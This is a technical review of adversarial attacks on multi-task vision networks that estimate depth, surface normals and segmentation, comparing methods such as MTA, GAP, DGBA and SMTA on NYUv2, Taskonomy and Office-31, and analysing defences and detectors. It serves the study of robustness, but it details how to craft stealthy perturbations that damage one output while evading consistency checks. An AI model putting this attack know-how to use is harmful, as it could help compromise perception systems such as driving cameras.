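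Adding a constant to an error before taking its logarithm also changes its weight. Guo and colleagues took their error functions from *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (Liu, Johns and Davison, 2018), where the normal loss is minus the dot product. This is −1 for a perfect prediction, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so they must have added a constant, but they don't state which. Adding 2 instead of 1 would raise the loss at an error of 33° from 0.16 to 1.16 and reduce the weight of the normals to about a seventh.

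They write that the logarithm was important to the attack's performance but report no comparison without it. Better evidence comes from ordinary training. In *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained multi-task networks on NYUv2 with and without the logarithm, three times each. Without it, the networks were on average 1.78% worse than separate networks for each task, with a spread of 0.45 between runs. With it, they were 0.06% better, with a spread of 0.09. The logarithm also helped on four other datasets, although on one the gain was smaller than the spread. *LDC-MTL* (2025) takes the logarithm of each loss divided by its initial value, which gives the same gradient, and reports more stable training.

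### Damage on NYUv2

The attacked network, DMTL, has shared early layers and separate outputs for depth, normals and segmentation into 13 categories. The images were 384 by 288 pixels, and the budget was 5 on the 0–255 scale. For GAP, Guo and colleagues trained a separate generator for each task. Bold in the table marks the stronger attack of each pair.

| | Clean | GAP, universal | MTA, universal | GAP, per-image | MTA, per-image |
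|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU | 18.63% | 5.19% | **5.09%** | 1.34% | **1.29%** |
| Pixels with correct category | 53.50% | 19.86% | **19.23%** | 6.29% | **6.27%** |
| Absolute depth error | 0.630 m | 1.641 m | **1.651 m** | **1.851 m** | 1.796 m |
| Relative depth error | 0.250 | 0.552 | **0.557** | **0.626** | 0.605 |
| Mean angular error | 33.0° | **69.5°** | 68.6° | 69.2° | **69.7°** |
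| Median angular error | 28.9° | **72.6°** | 71.6° | 72.5° | **73.4°** |
| Within 11.25° | 17.77% | 4.09% | **3.66%** | 2.26% | **1.97%** |
| Within 22.5° | 39.26% | 10.52% | **10.00%** | 7.19% | **6.67%** |
| Within 30° | 51.92% | 15.02% | **14.62%** | 11.27% | **10.76%** |

All four attacks did severe damage. MTA's universal noise multiplied the absolute depth error by 2.6, the relative error by 2.2 and the mean angular error by 2.1. It also cut the share of normals within 11.25° to about a fifth.

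The absolute error rose more than the relative error because much of the new error was on distant surfaces. Dividing the absolute error by the relative error gives the average true depth, weighted by each pixel's relative error. This average rose from 2.5 metres on clean images to 3.0 metres under MTA's universal noise.

Guo and colleagues compared the outputs only with ground truth, but the minimum average change caused by the attack can be worked out from the rise in error. The mean depth error rose by 1.02 metres, so the predicted depths must have changed by at least that much on average. By the same reasoning, the normals must have turned by at least 35.6° on average.

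Computing new noise for each image strengthened the attack on segmentation much more than the attack on normals. It reduced the share of pixels with the correct category from about 19% to 6%, but the mean angular error of the normals hardly changed.

### The measures disagree on the stronger attack

Under universal noise, GAP causes larger mean and median angular errors, but MTA leaves fewer pixels within each of the three thresholds. GAP must have left more normals nearly correct while making others less accurate than MTA did. MTA is therefore the stronger attack for someone who needs a minimum number of accurate normals, although GAP is stronger by average error.

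With per-image noise, GAP does more damage to depth by both measures, while MTA does more damage to normals by all five. Guo and colleagues conclude that MTA outperforms GAP in most cases, and it leads on seven of the nine measures for each type of noise. However, five of the nine measure normals, so counting wins favours the attack that does better on them.

Whether per-image noise is stronger than universal noise also depends on the measure. Guo and colleagues write that it is stronger on all tasks. For GAP's attack on normals, the threshold results support this, but the mean and median errors are slightly lower with per-image noise.

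Which of the two per-image attacks gets the higher combined score depends on the measures included. Lin and colleagues average the relative changes over the measures within each task, and then over the tasks. By this method MTA leads by 1.4%, but GAP leads by 0.1% if only the mean and median are used for the normals. The lead changes mainly because a drop from 2.26% to 1.97% in the share of pixels within 11.25° counts as a 13% improvement in the attack, although it involves only 0.3% of the pixels.

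### Labels give a clearer answer

The same paper also tests both attacks on Office-31, a dataset of 4,110 pictures of objects in 31 categories. The pictures come from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Guo and colleagues treated each source as a task and trained a separate classifier for it. The classifiers' clean accuracies were 78.7%, 98.3% and 91.5%. With a budget of 5, the results were:

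| Source and noise | GAP: fooling rate | GAP: accuracy | MTA: fooling rate | MTA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, universal | 88.3% | 12.6% | 90.2% | 9.4% |
| SLR, universal | 75.7% | 24.4% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Webcam, universal | 78.3% | 20.9% | 82.1% | 17.0% |
| Amazon, per-image | 82.1% | 16.2% | 83.0% | 16.1% |
| SLR, per-image | 65.5% | 34.5% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Webcam, per-image | 90.7% | 9.3% | 81.3% | 18.3% |

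In every row, the attack with the higher fooling rate also leaves the lower accuracy. With a budget of 10, the two measures agree in five of six comparisons, and in the sixth the fooling rates are equal. The measures disagree only in an average over the three sources, where GAP's universal noise has a fooling rate 0.01 points higher than MTA's but leaves accuracy 0.29 points higher.

The fooling rate and the accuracy under attack agree because they count nearly the same images. If a classifier labels an image correctly, any change of label is an error, so only images it already mislabels can make the two measures add up to anything other than 100%. For the SLR pictures, where clean accuracy was 98.3%, they add up to 100% in all four results at a budget of 5. Mean angular error and within-t° accuracy have no such link, because a normal that is already 40° off can turn further and raise the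 mean without changing the accuracy at any of the thresholds.

### Small gaps, single runs and a weak network

Guo and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no spread for any result, so it is unclear which of the small gaps would persist if training were repeated. On NYUv2, the universal attacks differ by 1 centimetre, or 0.6%, in absolute depth error, and the per-image attacks differ by 0.02 percentage points in the share of pixels assigned the correct category. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the average performance of trained networks varied between runs by about 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. This variation is similar in size to MTA's lead on depth, although it was measured on normally trained networks rather than attack generators.

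The Office-31 percentages are consistent with test sets of 230 to 235 pictures per source, so several gaps at a budget of 10 amount to a single picture. The larger gaps at a budget of 5 involve many pictures, but they don't all favor the same method. With per-image noise, MTA's fooling rate is 15 points higher on the SLR pictures and 9 points lower on the webcam pictures. Guo and colleagues suggest that including the webcam task improved results on the other tasks but worsened them on the webcam task itself. Chance differences in training could also explain the result.

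They also didn't compare MTA with PGD or another iterative attack. Their generators were probably much weaker than the strongest possible attack. On Office-31, universal noise fooled more images on average than per-image noise, even though a per-image generator could in principle return the universal pattern for every image. The damage in both tables is therefore a lower limit on the damage possible within the budget.

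MTA's advantage in size and speed is clearer. Its per-image generator has 1.33 million parameters, compared with a total of 3.77 million for GAP's three generators, and it produces all three perturbations in 126 milliseconds instead of 342. These savings come from sharing the encoder. They matter little for universal noise, which the attacker needs to generate only once.

DMTL was also a weak network. Its clean results were close to those of a simple multi-task baseline that Liu, Johns and Davison trained in 2018. That baseline had an absolute depth error of 0.65 metres and a mean angular error of 33.7°. Lin and colleagues later reached 0.38 metres and 23.6° on images of the same size, using a plain sum of task losses and a pretrained encoder. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) gives mean angular errors on NYUv2 for two current models that estimate normals, 16.9° for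 Lotus-2 and 17.8° for Vision Banana.

Only 17.8% of DMTL's normals were within 11.25° before the attack, so it could lose at most 17.8 points on that measure. The network trained by Lin and colleagues started at 35%, so it could lose about twice as much. The MTA results don't show whether a better network would also lose more.

### Attacked normals compared with random directions

MTA's universal noise left 3.7%, 10.0% and 14.6% of normals within the three thresholds. Random camera-facing directions would score lower, even on a wall that faces the camera squarely, so some accurate normals survived. The per-image noise left 2.0%, 6.7% and 10.8%, about what random camera-facing directions would score on a mixture of surfaces.

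A network that returned one wrong direction for every surface in a room could have similar scores, so the attacked outputs weren't necessarily random.

### Transfer to a second network

Guo and colleagues also added the noise they had computed for DMTL to MTAN's input images. MTAN, a multi-task network introduced by Liu, Johns and Davison, uses attention masks to select features for each task from a shared network.

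| MTAN's output | Clean | Universal noise | Per-image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU | 21.0% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Absolute depth error | 0.637 m | 1.324 m | 1.414 m |
| Relative depth error | 0.263 | 0.442 | 0.469 |
| Mean angular error | 30.6° | 47.8° | 46.7° |
| Median angular error | 26.2° | 45.8° | 45.0° |
| Within 11.25° | 20.5% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Within 22.5° | 43.7% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
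| Within 30° | 56.5% | 30.6% | 29.4% |

The measures disagree here too. Universal noise causes the larger mean and median angular errors, while per-image noise leaves fewer normals within every threshold.

How well the attack transferred also depends on the measure. For universal noise, the increase in MTAN's absolute depth error was 67% of the increase in DMTL's. The corresponding figure was 48% for the increase in mean angular error and 93% for the drop in the share of normals within 11.25°. The transfer looks almost complete on that last measure because DMTL had so few accurate normals to lose.

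Even so, the noise transferred much better than the targeted perturbations of Wong and colleagues or the fixed noise that Mathew and colleagues computed for single networks. One likely reason is that DMTL and MTAN had learned the same three tasks from the same dataset. Guo and colleagues tested only this pair of networks, in one direction, and didn't test GAP's transfer, so their results don't show whether sharing an encoder between tasks makes the noise transfer better.

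### One perturbation for several outputs

An attacker who wants to spoil all of a network's outputs at once needs a single perturbation, because the outputs all come from the same image. MTA produces three perturbations, one for each task, and Guo and colleagues don't report how the noise for one task affects the others. In their 2020 work on depth attacks, Zhang and colleagues optimised one universal perturbation against both depth and segmentation. They added the two losses with preset weights, expecting the segmentation loss to strengthen the attack on depth.

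Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, instead adjusted the weights during the attack so that the steering and speed losses improved at similar rates. They computed one perturbation to disrupt both outputs across all the frames of a driving video. Adjusting the weights worked better than equal weights in most cases. They also reported the share of frames with an error above a threshold, because both outputs are continuous. With the perturbation, 96.3% of frames had a steering error of more than 3.5°.

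Universal noise may be less effective on newer networks. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, a foundation model that estimates depth, 3D points and camera positions from several photographs. They report that a fixed pattern failed, while a generator that computed noise from the photographs succeeded. The attack part of the generator's loss is the average distance of the predicted 3D points from the origin, and reducing it shrinks the whole scene towards a single point. Because this part covers only one output, the generator doesn't need to balance tasks. The rest of the loss keeps the noise hard to see.

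## Attacks that spoil depth or normals and leave the other outputs intact

A multi-task network computes depth, normals and category labels from the same internal features, so noise aimed at one output usually damages the others as well. An attacker may welcome the extra damage, but it can also reveal the attack, because three bad outputs are easier to notice than one. Researchers have built both attacks that damage all the outputs and attacks that damage only the chosen one, and the two kinds differ mainly in how they weight each task's gradient.

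### Balancing gradients to damage every output

The simplest way to attack all outputs with one perturbation is to sum the task losses and run PGD on the total. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, found that on NYUv2 this had much the same effect as attacking segmentation alone, which suggests that the segmentation gradient dominated the other two. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) describes the same obstacle in attacks on several networks at once, where the problem was one dominant gradient rather than conflicting gradients.

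Zhang, Liu and their co-workers proposed a remedy called DGBA, short for dynamic gradient balancing attack. It aims for the largest average relative rise in the n task losses:

maximise (1/n)·Σ (Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x)) / Lᵢ(x).

For a small perturbation δ, each numerator is roughly the gradient of Lᵢ times δ, so the sign of Σ ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ gives the best direction to move each colour value. At each later step, the algorithm divides by the current loss instead of the clean one, so the direction becomes the gradient of Σ log Lᵢ. The MTA generator is trained to increase the same sum.

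Zhang and colleagues scored the attack by averaging the percentage by which each measure got worse, first within each task and then across tasks. They call the result average relative performance (ARP) and report it for eight NYUv2 models, which ranged from three separate networks to one network with a fully shared encoder. With PGD and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, DGBA had the highest ARP on seven of the eight. On the model with the fully shared encoder, an attack on depth alone scored 105.7% and DGBA 88.5%. Depth error has no upper limit, so an attack that concentrates on depth can raise the average more than one that harms every task.

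They also measured how far damage spreads by dividing the ARP of the other tasks by that of the attacked task. Between separate networks and a fully shared encoder, this ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for normals and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth. The low figures for depth could reflect a very large depth error in the denominator rather than little harm to the other outputs.

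### Protecting the other outputs with negative weights

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, set out to stop this spread. (They are a different group from the one that built MTA.) Their attack, SMTA, damages one chosen task t and must leave every other task no worse than before:

maximise L_t(x + δ), subject to Lᵢ(x + δ) ≤ Lᵢ(x) for every other task i, and |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

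Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) had earlier taken a similar approach to classification in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*. They attacked one task of a multi-task classifier and added a penalty to limit the damage to the others.

Constraints on several losses are hard to handle directly, so SMTA replaces them with a weighted sum:

maximise Σ wᵢ·Lᵢ(x + δ), with w_t positive and every other weight negative.

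A negative weight rewards the attack for keeping that task's loss low. If the weight is too close to zero, the protected output still suffers. If it is too far below zero, the attack spends its budget on improving the protected output and does less damage to the target. In the manual version, the attacker starts with small negative weights and repeats the whole attack with larger ones until every protected task meets its constraint. The automatic version adjusts the weights as it goes:

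1. Take one PGD step on the weighted sum.
2. For each protected task, replace wᵢ with wᵢ − λᵢ·(Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x)).
3. If that task's loss is at or below its clean value, multiply its step size λᵢ by a factor α, which makes later adjustments smaller.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a protected task has a clean loss of 0.40, a weight of −0.5 and a λ of 1. If a step raises its loss to 0.50, the weight moves to −0.6 and protects the task more strongly. If the next step lowers the loss to 0.35, the weight rises to −0.55, which leaves more of the budget for the target.

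The rule resembles the standard way of enforcing constraints with Lagrange multipliers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the step size never grows again, so a violation late in the attack gets only a small correction. Second, the rule doesn't prevent weights from crossing zero. If a protected loss stayed far below its clean value, its weight could become positive, and the attack would start to harm the output it should protect.

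Noise can ruin one output of a shared network and spare the others because the attacker can choose many colour values, 331,776 in a 384 by 288 pixel NYUv2 image, and has only two outputs to protect. Suppose the gradients of the target and of one protected task have a cosine of 0.3. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, removing the part that raises the protected loss leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or 95%, of the first-order rise in the target's loss. Protection would weaken the attack substantially only if the two tasks responded to almost the same noise.

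### Damage on NYUv2 and the unit of the depth error

At a budget of 8/255, the automatic attack on depth raised the depth error from 40.6 to 225.1. The tables give no unit, but the figures are almost certainly centimetres, so the error rose from 0.41 to 2.25 metres. They cannot be metres, because the scenes are indoors, and other multi-task networks on NYUv2 have errors of around 0.4 metres. Guo and colleagues took their measures from *Auto-λ* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2022), where depth errors on NYUv2 are also between 40 and 52. For disparity on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, *Auto-λ* lists a single-task error of 0.84, while the SMTA tables start from 81.5, so Guo and colleagues evidently multiplied by 100.

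The budgets also need converting. Guo and colleagues scale colours from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so their 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 allow changes of 1, 2 and 4 levels on the 0–255 scale. The results at 8/255 were:

| Target and attack | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error | Mean angular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.6% | 0.41 m | 23.4° |
| Depth, ordinary | 14.6% | 2.41 m | 41.2° |
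| Depth, manual SMTA | 47.1% | 2.30 m | 22.0° |
| Depth, automatic SMTA | 52.8% | 2.25 m | 22.4° |
| Normals, ordinary | 18.9% | 0.93 m | 68.1° |
| Normals, manual SMTA | 47.7% | 0.40 m | 66.6° |
| Normals, automatic SMTA | 46.9% | 0.38 m | 63.3° |

The ordinary attack runs PGD on the target task's loss alone. Attacking normals this way also more than doubled the depth error, and attacking depth also raised the angular error by 18°. SMTA removed this side damage and kept most of the intended effect. Its automatic version achieved 92% of the ordinary attack's rise in depth error and 89% of its rise in angular error.

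At smaller budgets, protection cost the attacker almost nothing:

| Budget as stated | Depth, ordinary | Depth, automatic | Normals, ordinary | Normals, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.07 m | 1.06 m | 40.4° | 40.0° |
| 4/255 | 1.67 m | 1.69 m | 53.9° | 53.9° |
| 8/255 | 2.41 m | 2.25 m | 68.1° | 63.3° |

A change of at most one colour level was enough to make the depth error 2.6 times as large.

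At 4/255, the protected attack on depth did slightly more damage than the unrestricted one. The gap was large on Cityscapes, where at 8/255 the unrestricted attack raised the disparity error from 0.82 to 8.2 and automatic SMTA raised it to 10.1. The unrestricted attack can use every perturbation that SMTA can, so with a perfect search it would do at least as much damage. Unrestricted PGD must therefore have missed much more damaging perturbations, and its results understate how vulnerable the network is.

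### What "intact" means without ground truth

The constraint applies to the loss on each image, but the tables give averages over the test set, so a protected output can get worse on some images even when its average error is at or below the clean value. With IFGSM, an iterative attack closely related to PGD, even the averages ended slightly above the clean value for two of the protected disparity errors on Cityscapes.

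SMTA also needs ground-truth labels, because it compares each protected output with them. The perturbation therefore carried information from the labels, which is how an attack on depth could improve segmentation from 46.6% to 52.8%. An attacker with a live camera feed has no labels and would have to use the clean prediction as the reference. The loss on a protected depth or normals output would then start at its minimum, so the constraint would forbid any change to that output. The attacker would have to allow some tolerance, and Guo and colleagues didn't test how much damage is possible with one.

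An output can change even when its error stays about the same. The depth error was 0.41 metres before the automatic attack on normals and 0.38 metres after it, but the depth map could still have changed by up to 0.79 metres on average if the new errors were in the opposite direction from the old ones.

### The adversarially trained network and its missing baseline

Guo and colleagues repeated the attacks on networks trained on PGD-perturbed images. At 8/255, the depth error was 0.74 metres and the angular error was 34.4°, compared with 2.25 metres and 63.3° for the undefended network, so the training helped under attack.

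Adversarial training usually makes clean predictions worse, but the table doesn't show how much it did so here, because the row for clean images repeats the undefended network's scores exactly (46.56, 40.57 and 23.41). If the defended network's true clean error was 0.41 metres, the attack raised it by 82%, but if it was 0.60 metres, the attack raised it by only 23% and much of the remaining error came from the defence. The missing baseline also affects the results for the protected outputs, since the table compares them with the clean scores of a different network.

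The IFGSM results suggest that the clean error did go up. When this ordinary attack targeted segmentation at 2/255, the depth error was 0.59 metres on the defended network and 0.52 on the undefended one. The same attack reduced the defended network's mIoU to 29.5% at 2/255 but only to 30.1% at 4/255. A larger budget should do at least as much damage to the same network, so Guo and colleagues may have trained a separate network for each budget. If they did, three baselines are missing.

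Two other cells are probably copying mistakes. They give errors of 0.40 and 0.39 metres for the manual and automatic IFGSM attacks on the defended network's depth at 8/255. Both are below the clean error, although the attacks were meant to raise it and the ordinary attack reached 0.76 metres.

Zhang and colleagues compared each defended network's scores under attack with its own scores before the attack. Without a defence, an attack on depth had an ARP of 105.7%. After adversarial training, it was between 12.8% and 25.5%, depending on which attack had supplied the training images. Training on images perturbed to target only normals protected least. Balanced DGBA images and images from the plain sum of losses protected about equally well, so the balancing that made the attack stronger added little as a defence. ARP can understate the damage here, because the same rise in metres gives a lower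 percentage when the clean error is higher.

### Ratios of performance before and after the attack

To compare damage across tasks, Guo and colleagues divide performance after the attack by performance before it. For errors, where lower is better, they divide the error before the attack by the error after it. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and smaller values mean more damage. The table gives these ratios for the automatic attack at 8/255, and each row shows the task under attack. The last column gives the percentage by which the measure got worse, as in ARP.

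| Output under attack | Before | After | Ratio | Percentage worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 46.6% | 12.3% | 0.26 | 74% |
| Depth error | 0.41 m | 2.25 m | 0.18 | 455% |
| Mean angular error | 23.4° | 63.3° | 0.37 | 170% |

Segmentation suffered more than normals as measured by the ratio, but normals suffered more than twice as much as segmentation as measured by the percentage. The rankings differ, even though both columns come from the same measurements, because mIoU can fall by at most 100%, while an error can grow by several hundred per cent.

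The two geometric outputs also differ in how far their ratios can fall. Depth error can keep growing after the map has become useless, so its ratio can approach zero, but angular error cannot exceed 180°, which keeps the ratio for this network's normals at or above 0.13. Directions spread at random over the whole sphere would have a mean error of 90° and a ratio of 0.26. At the observed error of 63.3°, little of the original information survives, yet the ratio of 0.37 looks like the mildest damage in the table.

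Ratios also depend on how accurate the network was before the attack. A better network with a clean error of 17° would have a ratio of 0.27 at the same attacked error of 63.3°, though its attacked normals would be no worse. This affects Guo and colleagues' comparison of multi-task and single-task networks. At 4/255, PGD raised the error of a network trained only for depth from 0.55 to 1.89 metres, while SMTA raised the multi-task network's from 0.41 to 1.69. They count the single-task attack as stronger because its final error is higher. By their own ratio, the multi-task attack is stronger, at 0.24 compared with 0.29 for the single-task one.

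A fairer scale would measure how far the attack moved each output's error from its clean value towards the error of a predictor that ignores the image. Such a predictor could always return the average training depth at each pixel for depth, and the average training direction for normals. The SMTA tables include no such predictor.

### Checking depth against normals

Depth determines the normals, so a system that predicts both can compute a second set of normals from its depth map and compare the two sets. If SMTA spoils only one of the outputs, the two sets should disagree. The angle between the two normals at a pixel is at least the difference between their errors and at most the sum. Suppose the normals computed from depth are off by 30° on average, because small bumps in a depth map tilt them strongly. When SMTA raises the error of the directly predicted normals to 63.3°, the average disagreement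 must be at least 33°. But on clean images it could already be as high as 53°, so it would take an experiment to find out whether a threshold could separate attacked images from clean ones.

An attack on depth could evade the check more easily. The rescaling attacks of Wong and colleagues would cause no extra disagreement, because they leave the computed normals unchanged. SMTA's attack on depth uses an L1 loss, which tends to enlarge existing errors and so would break surfaces where pixels that are too near meet pixels that are too far. The breaks would probably show in the computed normals, but an attacker who knew about the check could add the disagreement to the objective with a negative weight, as for a protected task.

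Nobody appears to have tested whether comparing predicted depth with predicted normals can detect such attacks. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict depth and segmentation, then extracted edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation map. Their detector compares each pair of edge maps using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below thresholds set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean images. The table gives the share of images that triggered an alarm, by perturbation strength on the 0–255 scale. All the attacks used PGD.

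| Dataset and perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, attack on depth | 5% | 5% | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| KITTI, attack on both outputs | 6% | 6% | 26% | 74% | 98% |
| KITTI, attack on both outputs and the detector | 5% | 8% | 28% | 77% | 96% |
| KITTI, random Gaussian noise | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, attack on depth | 6% | 23% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

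SMTA's strongest attack changes colours by at most 4 levels. At that strength, the detector caught 75% of the depth attacks on Cityscapes but only 16% on KITTI. At strengths 1 and 2 on KITTI, it flagged attacked images no more often than clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD can do serious damage at strengths up to 4 without being detected.

The row for random noise shows another limitation, which is that the detector responds partly to grain in the image. On KITTI, noise of strength 8 triggered the alarm more often than any PGD attack of that strength. Noise adds edges to the image, which lowers two of the three similarities even if the outputs are still good. Comparing depth with normals would avoid this problem because it would not use the image. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) had earlier checked whether a photograph and a depth map were consistent, but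 the purpose was to tell whether the picture showed a real scene, and the depth map came with the photograph, not from a network under attack.

To attack both outputs and the detector, Klingner and colleagues subtracted the edge mismatch from the attack's loss, with a fixed weight of 0.01 or 1. This made almost no difference, and they conclude that even an attacker who knows everything about the system cannot fool the detector. Tests with two fixed weights don't support so strong a conclusion. SMTA raises the weight of a constraint until the perturbation satisfies it, and no one has yet tested a detector of this kind against an attack that does the same with the edge mismatch. SMTA would also keep the segmentation map accurate, so its edges would still match those of the image. The detector could then flag the attack only if the edges of the spoiled depth map disagreed with both.

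## Extra tasks and extra cues as a defence on Taskonomy

A shared encoder lets damage spread between outputs, but it may also protect the network. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that networks trained on more tasks are harder to attack. They tested this mainly on Taskonomy, an indoor dataset with labels for many tasks per image. A critical reply and a later defence that predicts one output from several cues both used the same dataset.

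### Why the gradients of different tasks might cancel

Mao and colleagues define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. For small perturbations, this is the budget times the size of the loss gradient. If the loss is the average over M tasks, its gradient R is the average of the task gradients rᵢ:

R = (1/M)·Σ rᵢ.

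Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. If they all have zero mean and the same variance, vulnerability is proportional to 1/√M. Correlated gradients cancel less. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the general formula simplifies to

vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)·ρ) / M ).

With 11 unrelated tasks, vulnerability is 30% of its single-task value. If ρ is 0.5, it is 74% of that value, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 71%.

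This result covers an attack on all tasks at once, measured by their average loss. An attacker targeting only depth follows the depth gradient, which the other tasks don't cancel, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that sharing a network makes depth estimates safer. The assumption of equal variance is also doubtful. When Mao and colleagues added tasks to a Taskonomy network one at a time, the joint gradient shrank with every task except depth. They attribute this exception to the wide range of depth values.

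The protection also depends on the type of budget. The proof uses the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but most attacks limit the change to each colour value separately, so the relevant size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values. Suppose one task has the gradient (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a Euclidean length of 0.71, but its absolute values still add up to 1. Tasks that respond to different pixels therefore give no protection under such a budget, because the attacker can use the full ε on every pixel at once.

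### 110 pairs of tasks

Mao and colleagues tested attacks on single tasks. Their 11 tasks included segmentation, surface normals, several kinds of edges and keypoints, and depth measured both in the usual way, along the camera's axis, and as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the camera. They trained one network for each task alone, then 110 networks that each combined a main task with one auxiliary task. The auxiliary loss had a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, compared with 1 for the main task. They attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

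Segmentation is scored by mIoU and the other tasks by mean absolute errors in different units. To compare them, Mao and colleagues divided each change by the result of the single-task network:

improvement = (E_single − E_pair) / E_single,

where E is the error under attack. For mIoU, where higher is better, the sign is reversed. The table shows some of the results for depth and normals, with errors multiplied by 100.

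| Auxiliary task | Depth: clean | Attacked | Improvement | Normals: clean | Attacked | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 11.49 | – | 7.00 | 40.93 | – |
| Segmentation | 2.73 | 4.71 | 59% | 7.18 | 35.17 | 14% |
| Image reconstruction | 3.17 | 4.98 | 57% | 6.86 | 35.73 | 13% |
| Surface curvature | 4.69 | 5.04 | 56% | 7.14 | 41.21 | −1% |
| 3D edges | 3.09 | 12.23 | −6% | 6.93 | 37.07 | 9% |
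| Normals | 2.85 | 11.62 | −1% | – | – | – |
| Depth | – | – | – | 7.09 | 42.87 | −5% |

Mao and colleagues report that adding an auxiliary task improved the result under attack in 90 of 110 comparisons, with an average improvement of 10.2% across all 110. Their matrix shows 88 improvements, plus two changes within 0.2% of zero. On clean images, 70 of the 110 improved. Depth and normals are the two most closely related tasks in the table, but using either as the auxiliary task did not improve the other.

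The count of 90 is weaker evidence than it seems. For each pair, Mao and colleagues trained a network with each of the two auxiliary weights and kept the one that did better under attack. If the auxiliary task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would beat a single baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of 110 comparisons. Each baseline is also used in ten comparisons, so one poorly trained baseline could produce ten apparent improvements.

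The average depends heavily on the two depth tasks, which contribute 41% of the total improvement. The Euclidean depth results are suspect, because all 11 networks have a lower listed error under attack than on clean images. The percentages would still be correct if the cause were a mistake in the unit, but they would be meaningless if the attack had failed. Without Euclidean depth, the average improvement is 9.0%.

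The network trained on depth and surface curvature had a clean error 64% higher than that of the depth-only network, but 50 steps of PGD raised its error by only 0.35, compared with 8.64 for the depth-only network. It may really be that stable, or its gradients may be a poor guide to damaging perturbations, so that PGD misses them. Only a different attack can rule out this second possibility, which is called gradient masking.

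Extra tasks also helped when combined with adversarial training, a stronger defence. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on Cityscapes, adding segmentation lowered the depth error under 100 steps of PGD from 2.85 to 2.61.

### Larger budgets and larger encoders

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the study with 935 networks trained on combinations of the same 11 tasks. They weighted all tasks equally and ran 25 steps of PGD at 8/255, twice the budget Mao and colleagues used.

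Extra tasks made networks more robust when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but not reliably when it limited the change to each colour value and was above 4/255. Larger encoders did worse. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task networks. The 110 pairs were attacked with a budget of 4, so the two studies don't conflict on budget.

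They do use different measures. Ghamizi and colleagues average the relative rise in error over images and call the result relative task vulnerability:

v = mean of (E_attacked − E_clean) / E_clean.

Like ARP, the relative rise in error can make a network with a higher clean error look more robust. In Mao and colleagues' data, adding 3D edges raised the attacked depth error by 6% and the clean error by 8%, so the relative rise, computed from the average errors, fell slightly, from 303% to 296%. The two studies' measures therefore disagree on whether adding 3D edges helped slightly or failed.

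The table gives v for depth and normals, so lower is better. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The last column shows each task trained with the other.

| Output and attack | Loss weights | Alone | With segmentation | With Euclidean depth | With edges | With normals or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, PGD | equal | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Depth, PGD | tuned | – | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
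| Depth, Auto-PGD | equal | 23.9 | 17.2 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Depth, Auto-PGD | tuned | 23.2 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 15.9 |
| Normals, PGD | equal | 10.8 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Normals, PGD | tuned | – | 6.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Normals, Auto-PGD | equal | 19.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Normals, Auto-PGD | tuned | 18.5 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.1 |

Ghamizi and colleagues write that no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multi-task networks with the same main task. But in their results, normals were less vulnerable whichever task was added, under both attacks. With equal weights and PGD, adding a task reduced vulnerability in 11 of the 20 comparisons they list: all eight for normals and edges, three of eight for the two kinds of depth, and none of four for segmentation.

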